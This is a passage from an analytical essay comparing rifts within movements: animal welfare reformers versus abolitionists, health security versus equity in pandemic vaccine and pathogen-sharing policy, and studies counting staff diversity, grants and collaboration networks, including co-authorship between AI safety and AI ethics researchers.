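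Reformers and abolitionists disagree about the effects of reforms as well as about values. Singer and Bruce Friedrich, who then worked for PETA, argued in a joint essay that reforms gradually establish that animals have interests and so move them away from being property. Francione replied in Abolitionist Online that reforms make exploitation more efficient.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the facts. Suppose a reform cuts each hen's suffering by a fifth, but shoppers then feel better about eggs and buy more of them, so that farmers keep a tenth more hens. Total suffering changes to

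1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

of what it was. Singer could still support the reform, and would have to oppose it only if the flock grew by more than a quarter, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Francione would object even if the flock stayed the same size, because the hens would still be property. Experiments on whether reforms make people complacent could therefore change Singer's mind more easily than Francione's. But if reforms reliably led people to give up eggs, Francione would have a reason to reconsider too.

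The difference in values is clearest when a reform leads to no further reforms. Ingrid Newkirk, PETA's co-founder, saw no valid reason for an abolitionist to withhold support from a law requiring water for cattle on their way to slaughter. Such a law would make the cattle less thirsty, even though they would still be property and the law might never lead to another.

### The letter to Whole Foods

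On 24 January 2005 Singer wrote to John Mackey, the chief executive of Whole Foods Market, an American natural-food chain that also sells meat. He expressed "appreciation and support" for the company's "pioneering initiative" in setting what it called Farm Animal Compassionate Standards. According to Humane Myth, a website critical of such reforms that reprinted the letter, he wrote on behalf of 17 organisations, including PETA, the Humane Society of the United States, Farm Sanctuary and Vegan Outreach.

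Friends of Animals, an older charity, protested against the scheme the next day. Whole Foods planned to mark compliant meat with an "Animal Compassion" logo and had promised five percent of a day's sales to a new foundation for better farming. The letter was useful to the company, which turned down an interview with the trade paper Supermarket News but kept the letter on its website for nearly three years. Its shops also displayed the letter at their tills.

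Humane Myth complained that several years later Whole Foods had not put any of these standards into effect in the United States. If that is right, the plan the 17 groups endorsed had not yet improved conditions for animals there. According to the standards for pigs, farmers had few alternatives to killing sick piglets by a blow to the head.

A reformer answered Francione in an article published by Animal Charity Evaluators. The reformer had changed their own diet in stages and doubted they would have listened to anyone who told them veganism was the only answer. They had also found that praising people for a step in the right direction worked better than describing everything wrong with cage-free barns. This is one advocate's experience with individuals, and a supermarket may respond differently, for example by using the praise in its advertising.

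Singer and Mason discussed Whole Foods at some length in *The Way We Eat*. In The Abolitionist Approach's *Veganism*, Francione objected that they had called Mackey and his company "ethically responsible" and strict veganism "fanatical". He also criticised Tom Regan for making Mackey the main speaker at a conference in 2005. Regan was the best-known philosopher of animal rights and not a utilitarian, so his choice of speaker shows that a person could believe in rights without accepting Francione's strategy.

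Each side accuses the other of speciesism, the movement's word for prejudice in favour of one's own species. In The Abolitionist Approach's *Animal Welfare Regulation, “Happy Exploitation,” and Speciesism*, Francione recalls that Friedrich called him "deeply speciesist" for opposing reforms. Francione thinks the reformers are the speciesists, because they accept a gentler form of exploitation for animals but not for humans. Friedrich has the stronger argument, since people can ask guards to feed a prisoner they think should be free without approving of the prison. Francione's objection still holds, though, when reformers give awards to the animal industry.

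In January 2016 Direct Action Everywhere, a group known for disruptive protests, published its own *Letter to Whole Foods* after newspapers reported on undercover investigations. Its signatories condemned the company's standards and the five-step rating system it used by then. The two sides were no closer than they had been in 2005. An accompanying article, *Then and Now*, repeats the charge that the 2005 letter had given shoppers a "green light" to buy meat.

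### California's Propositions 2 and 12

In 2008, Californians approved Proposition 2, which required farmers in the state to give hens, calves and pregnant pigs enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. Proposition 12, which passed in 2018 with more than 60 percent of the vote, set minimum areas for these animals and banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less space, even on farms in other states. Wayne Pacelle, a former head of the Humane Society of the United States, was a key architect of both.

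Francione's premises imply that both measures were mistakes even if every farmer obeyed them. Other animal advocates opposed Proposition 12 because it was too weak. The Humane Farming Association, which campaigns against factory farms, complained that supporters of Proposition 2 had promised an end to cages by 2015, while Proposition 12 let farmers use them until the end of 2021. Both sides of that dispute wanted reform but disagreed about whether to accept one that was late and partial.

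The pork industry has fought Proposition 12 ever since. After the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in 2023, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to override it. Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* reports that the House put the latest of these, the Save Our Bacon Act, into its farm bill, which passed in April 2026 by 224 votes to 200. The Republican chairman of the Senate's agriculture committee left the act out of his bill, which needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, because he did not believe "a single Democrat" would vote for it.

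The American Veterinary Medical Association also supported the override, calling Proposition 12's requirements "not scientifically based". The Animal Welfare Institute, one of the 17 groups of 2005, found no evidence that the association had consulted its members, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). Congress had still not passed a farm bill on 4 December (Wyant, *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, so the override's chances will probably shrink.

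The attacks in court have mostly failed so far:

- The federal government sued California in 2025, arguing that a 1970 law on egg inspection overrides the state's rules for hens. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the government had not shown that the rules harmed it, according to Law & Crime's *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules*. In October a judge refused to dismiss the challenge but let California appeal on that same point first (Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*).
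- A similar federal suit against Michigan's cage-free law failed for the same reason as the first California ruling, CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* reports.
- Triumph Foods, a meatpacking company, has one claim left against Proposition 12. It concerns an exception for sales at federally inspected slaughterhouses in California, according to The New Lede's *Court narrows meat industry lawsuit over California’s animal welfare law*.

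This resistance is evidence against Francione's claim about efficiency. The National Pork Producers Council cites a study in which prices for the affected pork rose by nearly 20 percent in California, and an industry is unlikely to spend years fighting a rule that saves it money. But the law also illustrates Francione's other worry, because it has given one of its defenders a financial reason to keep raising pigs as well as to defend better treatment. Joe Maxwell, a hog farmer in Missouri, told Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, that he earns about 5 percent more for the pigs he sells in California and fears losing that market.

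### Hens out of cages

In 2007 Singer told the Los Angeles Times' *Animal welfare issue boiling* (2007) that company reforms were "hopeful signs" but that it was too soon to say whether they would change American farming. Nearly all American laying hens then lived in cages. By June 2026 about 148.8 million did not, according to USDA (2026), the US Department of Agriculture. Its count of hens that lay eggs for eating was about 312 million on 1 July, in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026), so the cage-free share was

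148.8 / 312 ≈ 48 percent.

The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* gives the same share for May. The share has changed a great deal in two decades, though a cage-free hen may still spend her whole life in a crowded barn.

Campaigners won many of these changes by pressing companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that companies had kept 92 percent of the promises due by 2024. A reader commenting on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* points out that this rate could overstate progress because it counts companies, not hens. If nine small firms buy a million eggs each and keep their promises, but one large firm buys 91 million and breaks its promise, the rate is 90 percent even though the kept promises cover only 9 percent of the eggs.

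The rate also leaves out promises due in 2025 or later, and several large companies have missed or weakened theirs. The American supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge* reports that Chick-fil-A called its 2026 target "uncertain" and blamed bird flu.

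The gap is widest in Asia. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' release published by LiveNews.co.nz, reports that ten international companies that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 had not confirmed doing so in Asia. IHG, a hotel group, reported that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its promise, but none in Greater China did. Unilever had reached 100 percent in Europe and North America but only 7 percent in Asia and Oceania by its last count, for 2023, and has said it will drop the worldwide goal.

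Laws may explain part of the success in richer markets. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten American states have banned cages for hens or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and that the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, so the timing of company promises does not prove that campaigns caused them. The retreat in Asia fits Francione's expectation that companies will not do much more than suits them, but the American figure fits it badly, because cage-free eggs generally cost more to produce. Singer and Friedrich's prediction has not come true either, since half of American hens are now cage-free but the law still treats all of them as property, as it did in 2005.

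### Status, money and who won

Abolitionists describe a difference in status between the two camps. In his reply to Singer and Friedrich, Francione contrasted a "grassroots" movement with "corporate" welfare organisations that he said dismissed dissent as "divisive". In *You Won't Believe This Shocking Whole Foods Healthcare Policy*, the sociologist Corey Wrenn criticises Singer on class grounds for urging privileged people to give through carefully chosen charities run by elites instead of challenging an unequal economy.

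But the groups did not split consistently by size or standing. Small local groups such as Bay Area Vegetarians and East Bay Animal Advocates joined the 2005 letter, while a well-established charity protested the scheme. Singer taught at Princeton and Francione at Rutgers, and both are white men. Newkirk and Friedrich, on Singer's side, are also white. Women have long made up most of the animal movement's activists. This may be a grievance against its male leaders, but it does not separate reformers from abolitionists. Without a count of each side's members, nobody can rule out a smaller demographic difference.

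Where reformers and abolitionists differ in status, the disagreement may have caused the difference. Francione says that he and others worked in the large organisations and became outsiders only after they came to see welfare reform as futile. A charity that negotiates with supermarkets also has little reason to hire someone who opposes every deal on principle.

Donors have widened the gap. From 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy made large grants for cage-free campaigns to groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals. Donors who want measurable results can count hens moved out of cages much more easily than people who have stopped thinking of animals as property.

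In The Abolitionist Approach's *Abolitionist Animal Rights/Abolitionist Veganism*, Francione himself describes the supporters of what he calls "happy exploitation" as the "dominant faction" of the movement in the Americas, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The rift has not healed, since the two sides have not merged, agreed on shared demands or accepted a division of labour. It matters less to the reformers than it did, because they can raise money, win ballots and bargain with companies without the abolitionists' consent. It has probably hardened for the abolitionists, because they think each new success for the reformers gives shoppers another reason to keep buying eggs.

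## Health security and global health equity in pandemic policy

The two communities in pandemic policy have different priorities but, unlike the two sides of the animal movement, they depend on each other. Health security experts prepare for future outbreaks that could reach rich countries. Advocates of global health equity want treatment for the diseases that are killing poor people now. This division is much like the one between future and present harm in AI. But rich countries need virus samples from poor ones, and poor countries need the vaccines that companies make from those samples. In 2011 governments set out this exchange in a written agreement.

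### Lakoff's two regimes

The anthropologist Andrew Lakoff described the division in *Two Regimes of Global Health* (2010). In the regime he calls global health security, an emergency is an outbreak of a new or returning disease that could spread across borders. Such an outbreak may never happen, so planners cannot rank it by counting deaths. They build surveillance networks, stockpile drugs and rehearse their response. Governments of rich countries provide most of the money. Its experts work mainly for national health agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO).

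Lakoff calls the other regime humanitarian biomedicine. It responds to an emergency that is already under way, in which millions of people die of malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS although effective drugs exist. Its experts work for charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières, for universities, and for partnerships that develop drugs no company could sell at a profit. Much of their money comes from philanthropists such as Bill Gates and from aid budgets. They try to reach patients whether or not the local government functions, whereas health security depends on governments that can detect and report an outbreak.

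Lakoff, in *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, a post for the journal Humanity, argued that officials often blur health security and global health equity. The term "global health" suggests moral virtue and seems independent of politics, so it attracts support from many sources. Some spending serves both aims, since a laboratory that can identify a new influenza can also test for tuberculosis, but a stockpile of bird flu vaccine doesn't help tuberculosis patients.

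Appeals to security are still common. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that officials and drug company executives at the World Health Summit asked governments to treat preparedness as a national security asset rather than optional health spending.

### Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses

Since 1952, national laboratories have sent influenza samples to a network that WHO coordinates. A few large centres, in cities such as Atlanta, London, Melbourne and Tokyo, study the samples and help manufacturers get vaccine strains. The network relied largely on informal trust, according to *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*. In 2003, H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, re-emerged. Governments began to prepare vaccine for a possible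 pandemic, and some asked whether the system was fair.

By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had made an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking her government. Rich countries had priority for most of the world's limited vaccine production, so Indonesians would probably have to wait for a vaccine made from their own virus, or find it too expensive. Supari stopped sending virus samples, citing the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises each state's sovereignty over its genetic resources.

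Her critics replied that withholding a dangerous virus put everyone at risk, including Indonesians. Without recent samples, WHO's laboratories could not tell whether H5N1 was becoming easier to catch or resistant to drugs. The diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett attacked the idea of "viral sovereignty" in the Washington Post in 2008.

The dispute only partly fits Lakoff's scheme. Supari spoke of fairness to the poor, but she was asking for a pandemic vaccine, which is a tool of health security. She and her critics agreed that H5N1 was dangerous and that countries should prepare for it, but disagreed about whom the preparations would protect.

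In 2009 the H1N1 influenza virus caused a pandemic while governments were still negotiating over H5N1. Laboratories passed the new virus on for vaccine development within days of receiving it, according to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*. But rich countries had contracts for most of the early vaccine, and donated doses reached many poor countries only after the worst had passed. The pandemic was milder than experts had feared, but Supari's prediction about who would get the vaccine was right.

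### The bargain of 2011

WHO's members had called in May 2007 for a new system to cover both viruses and vaccines. They endorsed the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework four years later, as *Navigating the policy landscape* recounts. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* and *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* describe its terms, which work as follows:

1. A national laboratory that finds an influenza virus with pandemic potential sends a sample to the WHO network. A standard agreement covers transfers between the network's laboratories.
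2. The network's laboratories study the virus and prepare strains that manufacturers can use.
3. A company that wants the virus signs a separate, legally binding agreement with WHO. A vaccine maker typically promises either to donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, or to reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices. Companies can also offer antiviral drugs, or licences for manufacturers in developing countries.
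4. Manufacturers pay WHO a yearly sum based on their sales of seasonal influenza vaccine. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes these payments as not obligatory, though most manufacturers make them.
5. WHO spends the money on preparedness. In a pandemic it would distribute the vaccine according to need, so a country that supplied the virus would have no special claim.

This exchange is possible because both sides sign before either has a strong reason to refuse. A government can bargain over a virus only until it hands the virus over. A company gives up little by promising a tenth of a vaccine that does not exist yet, but once a pandemic begins, rich governments will pay very high prices for those doses.

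Neither side has to accept the other's priorities. A health minister who thinks tuberculosis matters far more than influenza can still send samples because the money improves her country's laboratories. A company can sign just to get the virus. Governments oversee the network and its budget together through WHO, so the framework counts as joint work and not only a shared demand.

### Has the exchange worked?

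The best evidence in its favour is WHO's own account, *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO has signed more than 100 agreements with companies and other institutions, which secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. It has collected $350 million, or roughly $23 million a year, and supported 86 countries. The number of agreements is misleading, because many of the signatories are research institutions that make no vaccine.

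The share of vaccine is modest too. If factories made 2 billion doses in the first six months of a pandemic, WHO would receive

0.11 × 2 billion = 220 million doses,

enough to give two doses each to 110 million people. That would cover many of the world's health workers but not the population of a country like Indonesia.

There has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver even this much. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* cites a 2019 Milbank Quarterly article in which the legal scholar Michelle Rourke predicts that the framework would secure the viruses but probably not the promised benefits. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts about WHO's bargaining power. A company's promise does not bind the government of the country where its factory is located,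 which can ban exports.

The binding agreements apply to physical samples, but companies can now make some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence alone. A company that downloads the sequence from a public database doesn't have to ask WHO for a sample or promise anything in return.

### Vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic

The 2011 framework covers only influenza, so it gave poor countries no claim to vaccines when COVID-19 appeared. In early January 2020 Chinese scientists put the virus's sequence in a public database, and companies started work at once. David Reddy, who heads the drug industry's international federation, says in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that this "worked incredibly well". Companies developed vaccines quickly, but rich countries bought enough to cover their populations several times over. Campaigners against poverty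 claim in Results UK's *Equity by Design* (2026) that unequal access to vaccines caused millions of deaths.

COVAX, an international scheme to buy and share vaccines, was meant to prevent this. WHO ran it with the vaccine alliance Gavi and with CEPI, an organisation that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but COVAX didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. CEPI (2025) credits it with delivering 2 billion doses in total to 146 countries and saving an estimated 2.7 million lives in the lower-income ones. CEPI is assessing a scheme it helped to run, and even if its estimate is right, many of the doses came after the virus had spread.

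COVAX had no right to receive vaccines before other buyers. Rich governments joined it but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often earlier. COVAX relied heavily on one Indian company, and India restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 during a deadly wave of infections at home. A voluntary arrangement like COVAX can secure little when every government wants the same doses.

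Governments also fought over patents. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products so that more companies could make them. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. Opponents argued that shortages of factories, trained staff and ingredients limited production more than patents did, and that weaker patents would discourage research. In June 2022 WTO members agreed that for five years developing countries could authorise production of patented COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent, but they left out tests and treatments. By then vaccines were no longer scarce in most places, so the decision came too late to show which side had been right.

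### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It does not bind any country yet, although WHO calls it legally binding. Countries cannot ratify it until they adopt an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which would extend the idea of the influenza exchange to other diseases.

Governments have already agreed on some of what manufacturers would provide during a pandemic. According to Sassmannshausen and Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests and reserve another 10 percent for WHO at cost. Together, these shares are nearly twice the share secured for influenza, but close to half of the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

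The dispute is mainly about when a company must commit. More than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two plans that governments have discussed since July 2026.

| Question | The Africa Group's "federated" model | The European Union's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data? | Countries and regional centres | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
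| How do users get access? | They register and accept terms | They choose among several routes, some of them open |
| When must a company promise benefits? | Before it gets access | At different stages, depending on the route |

Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developing countries also want licences to make the products and payments tied to companies' revenue. Their supporters object most to the open routes in the European plan. In AIDS Healthcare Foundation's *Legal Experts Warn Proposed Pandemic Deal Undermines Equity*, campaigners describe a "green light" route with no duty to share benefits and an "orange light" route for users who promise to sign a contract later, a promise they argue guarantees nothing.

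The European Union replied that full contracts for every user would slow research, burden small companies and tempt people to bypass the system. Its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained of a "transactional approach" and called the annex "ideologically driven". Indonesia, speaking for a group of 33 mostly developing countries, answered that there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know what each side had promised, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

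These positions mostly follow national wealth. Economic interests explain much of that, since Europe has large drug companies and most African countries import their vaccines. But China and India, which also have large vaccine industries, belong to the group that Indonesia speaks for. Countries' experience of COVID-19 also matters. Suerie Moon, who studies global health policy in Geneva, told NPR that poorer countries have "very bitter memories" of the pandemic and want "ironclad guarantees".

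The two plans are more alike than the speeches suggest. Both include a laboratory network under WHO, a tracking number for each sample, and binding contracts of some kind. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the September talks as mostly calm, although his organisation, the Third World Network, campaigns for the developing countries' position.

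A practical objection is that pathogens may be a poor bargaining tool. James Love, who directs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, points out in Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, that a company can often get the same pathogen from another source. Suppose a new virus reaches ten countries, and each has a one-in-ten chance of releasing the sequence without conditions. The chance that none of them does is only

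0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

Love would let everyone use the data and impose the duty to share when a company seeks approval to sell its product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network replies that poorer countries would lose their bargaining power, because a company that WHO approaches years later "can just say no". Love's plan could work if the governments of large, rich markets refused to approve products from companies that said no. A poor country that refused on its own would mainly deprive its own people. Pakistan's delegate gave a different reply in November, saying that data can be available somewhere without countries having timely, lawful and traceable access to them (*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Cullinan, 2026). At the same meeting Algeria, speaking for the African countries, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience", a phrase close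 to the title of Rourke's 2019 article on the influenza framework.

Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and extended it by a year. They had still not adopted the annex when the ninth round of talks ended on 13 November. The chairs reported "significant progress" on access and benefits and planned three more rounds for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027.

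Meanwhile the United States, which has left WHO, is offering individual countries health aid in return for pathogen data. Moon compares these deals to "termites in the wood of the house". Like the 2011 framework, they work by exchange, so a country can accept the aid without agreeing with American priorities. But a government that has promised its data to the United States has less to offer in the Geneva negotiations, and countries with no new virus to trade get nothing from separate deals.

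## Counts of staff, money and ties between groups

Critics in several of these movements complained about who held the jobs, who received the grants and who worked with whom. Researchers have since counted some of this. They need to count both groups to show that race, sex or money divides them, but many of these studies cover only one.

### Staff and boards of environmental groups

The best-known survey, Dorceta Taylor's *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (2014), covered 191 conservation organisations, 74 government environmental agencies and 28 foundations that make environmental grants. Minorities made up no more than 16 percent of the staff or board in any of the three types of organisation, although Taylor estimated that they were about 38 percent of the US population.

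In the conservation organisations, the minority share mostly fell as rank rose. Minorities made up 22.5 percent of interns, 12 percent of paid staff and 4.6 percent of board members, and only one of 114 presidents was not white. Diversity manager was the only one of the 25 senior positions Taylor examined that minorities were more likely than white people to hold, and only 12 organisations had that position. Women held 51 percent of the senior positions but only 23 percent of the presidencies, and most of the gains women had made had gone to white women.

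These figures come from an online survey that one officer filled in for each organisation. Only 20 percent of the organisations responded. Taylor dropped 155 of the 350 responses from conservation organisations because they were too incomplete, and some people had stopped at the questions about the diversity of their leaders. Organisations with few minority leaders may have been more likely to stop there, in which case the survey overstates how diverse the leaders were.

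Missing responses are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. Taylor compared conservation staff with the American science and engineering workforce, which was 29 percent minority. If all organisations were the same size, those that did not respond would have needed a minority share x such that

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × x = 29,

which makes x about 33 percent, nearly three times the share in those that did respond.

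The choice of comparison matters more. Asian Americans held 19 percent of science and engineering jobs but only 3 percent of conservation jobs, which accounts for most of the gap between the two workforces. Black, Hispanic and Native American people together held 10 percent of science and engineering jobs and 8.3 percent of conservation jobs, though they were 26 percent of adults. Conservation organisations were therefore only slightly worse than the scientific professions at employing the groups that had led the protests of 1990. Schools and universities must be part of the cause. But fundraisers and lobbyists don't need a science degree, and Taylor found that many organisations filled jobs by word of mouth and rarely recruited at colleges that mainly serve minorities.

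Few environmental groups publish figures on the make-up of their staff or board. Taylor later looked for such figures in the public profiles of 12,054 non-profits, according to the University of Michigan's *New Research Shows a Glaring Lack of Transparency in Environmental Organizations*. Only 3.7 percent disclosed any, and 2.7 percent, or about 325 organisations, disclosed race. Environmental justice groups were the most likely to report, but only 13.4 percent did, so published data cover few of the groups on either side.

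### The Green 2.0 report cards

Green 2.0, which campaigns for diversity in environmental organisations, has published staff figures every year since 2017. *Green groups' diversity push stalls in key areas* (Bravender, 2023) reports that people of color made up 38.2 percent of full-time staff at the 73 non-profits in the 2023 report card. That is within the 35 to 40 percent that the New Mexico organisers demanded in 1990. But 71.3 percent of senior staff were white, and diversity had not improved at that level or on boards since 2022.

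The gap between Taylor's 12 percent and Green 2.0's 38.2 percent overstates the increase because the samples differ. Taylor's sample included many small organisations, which were less diverse than the largest ones, while Green 2.0 relies on groups that volunteer their data, including most of the famous national ones.

Five of the organisations Bravender lists also received the 1990 letter, so their staff figures can be compared with whether they signed the climate platform the two sides published in 2019.

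| Organisation | White share of full-time staff, 2023 | Signed the climate platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 58 percent | Yes |
| NRDC | 58 percent | Yes |
| Wilderness Society | 65 percent | Yes |
| EDF | 70 percent | No |
| National Audubon Society | 73 percent | No |

The two organisations that did not sign have the whitest staff, as the identity explanation predicts. But with only five organisations, this would happen by chance one time in ten. The staff figures are also from four years after the platform, so signing may have helped the three signatories recruit people of color. And the EDF may have chosen not to sign because it supports carbon trading.

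The dates are also some evidence against the idea that the staff had to change first. In 2021, two years after the platform, people of color made up only 32.96 percent of full-time staff at the reporting groups, according to Philanthropy News Digest. The two sides had therefore agreed on shared demands before the average share reached the level demanded in 1990, though it had been rising since 2017.

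Bravender (2024) reported in *Green groups report decline in staff diversity* that the figure fell that year for the first time since Green 2.0 began tracking it. Green 2.0 put the fall at 9 percent, which would take the figure from 38.2 percent to about 35 percent if it means 9 percent of the earlier share, or to about 29 percent if it means 9 percentage points.

The set of organisations also changes from year to year, from 64 in the 2022 report card to 73 in 2023, so the average can change even if no organisation's staff does. A British survey avoids this problem by following the same organisations. In the 91 that had reported every year, the share of staff who were people of colour rose from 6.2 percent in 2022 to 8.4 percent in 2025, according to the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *The RACE Report 2025*.

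### Who receives the grants

The Tishman Environment and Design Center at the New School, a university in New York, studied grants by 12 large environmental foundations in 2016 and 2017, with a focus on the Midwest and the Gulf South. Its 2020 report found that environmental justice organisations received about $18 million of $1.34 billion:

18 / 1,340 ≈ 1.3 percent.

This supports the 1990 complaint that large groups got most of the money. It does not show what a fair share would be, which depends on how many justice groups there are, how many applied and what they could have done with more. The figure also depends on how grants are classified. If a foundation pays a national organisation to work with residents near a refinery, the money may not count as going to environmental justice, even if some of it reaches the residents.

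Green 2.0 (2021) reported that foundations also gave disproportionately to groups led by white people. But a director's race does not determine what the group works on. A person of color may run a wilderness charity, for example. A foundation that wanted to respond to complaints about both would have to count its grants once by the director's race and again by the group's work.

### Whom advocacy groups work for

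A diverse staff does not guarantee that an organisation works for its poorest members. For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), Dara Strolovitch surveyed officers of 286 national organisations that represented women, racial minorities or poor people. She asked how active their organisations were on issues that affected different parts of their membership. For a women's organisation, for example, violence against women could affect any member, while affirmative action in higher education mattered mainly to better-placed women and welfare mainly to poor ones.

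The organisations did considerably less on issues that affected a disadvantaged minority of their members than on issues that affected an advantaged minority. The number of members affected can't fully explain this, because both kinds of issue affected only a minority. In interviews, officers tended to describe the problems of better-off members as everyone's concern and those of poorer members as narrow, though many officers sincerely wanted to help the poorer members.

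Strolovitch's finding supports Crenshaw's argument that a movement can overlook some of the people it represents. Hostility towards those people isn't needed to explain the finding. The evidence is limited because the officers described their own activity, and because welfare and affirmative action differ in more ways than whom they affect. For example, Congress may be debating one and ignoring the other. Strolovitch recommended practices that the more successful organisations used, such as giving disadvantaged members board seats and making rules that put their issues higher on the agenda.

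### Women in nuclear policy

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research counted participants at international arms control and disarmament meetings for its 2019 report *Still Behind the Curve*. Women made up about 32 percent at the larger meetings and about 20 percent in small expert groups, and they led about a quarter of delegations. The figure for small groups is close to the share of women at Cohn's 1984 workshop, though one workshop in the United States is hardly comparable with decades of diplomacy.

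These numbers show that men still dominate official nuclear policy. To learn whether arms-control experts and activists differ in their share of men, someone would also have to count the staff and members of the abolition campaigns in the same way. A delegate's title usually indicates their sex but not their race, and there seems to be no comparable count of racial minorities in the field.

### Networks of climate groups

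Staff lists do not show whether two groups talk to each other. Taylor asked conservation organisations about this directly. Of the 107 that answered, 39 had not worked with any ethnic minority group in the previous three years, and 43 had not worked with any low-income group. They were used to collaborating, since 108 of 110 had worked with at least one other organisation, but they mostly did so with organisations like themselves.

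A network study covers many such relations at once, with organisations as nodes and the working relations between them as ties. A cluster is a set of organisations whose ties are mostly with each other. Jennifer Hadden used this method in *Networks in Contention* (2015) to identify the two clusters at Copenhagen, one of groups that mainly lobbied governments and the other of groups that mainly protested.

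Hadden argued that ties between organisations helped to make the clusters differ in their tactics and in how they described climate change. An organisation learned of plans from its partners, shared resources with them and cared what they thought of it, so whether it wrote a briefing paper or joined a blockade depended partly on whom it already knew. If so, a rift can maintain itself, because groups that stop meeting also stop influencing each other.

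An organisation's choice of tactics can also shape its ties, since one that wants to blockade a conference will look for partners who want the same. Hadden's interviews help here because activists could explain how they had chosen their partners and tactics. Without the interviews, a map of two clusters could equally reflect a quarrel, a division of labour or groups that simply didn't know each other.

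### Co-authors in AI research

Two teams have measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics in published papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied which researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. In their network, two authors have a tie if they coauthored a paper. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

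The study sorted authors into safety and ethics camps by the keywords in their papers. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches, so it ranges from 0 (only ethics keywords) to 1 (only safety keywords). An author's score combines the scores of their papers. On this measure, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were between authors in the same camp. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, the share would have been roughly half, because the camps were similar in size.

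Part of this result follows from the definition. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores, so collaborating makes them look more alike. If a researcher's papers match only safety keywords, everyone who has written with her has at least one such paper, so none of her co-authors can be a pure ethics author. Ties between the camps must therefore involve some of the 51 percent of authors whose work matches both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks in which they randomly shuffled the authors' labels. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so it does not correct for this problem.

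Their other measurements suggest a smaller gap. They counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other in five steps, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. This was possible for 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But it was possible for only 15 percent of pairs within AI ethics, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be linked in this way to a safety author than to another ethics author.

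Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when camp labels were assigned at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers have many co-authors, whatever their subject.

### Few ties without hostility

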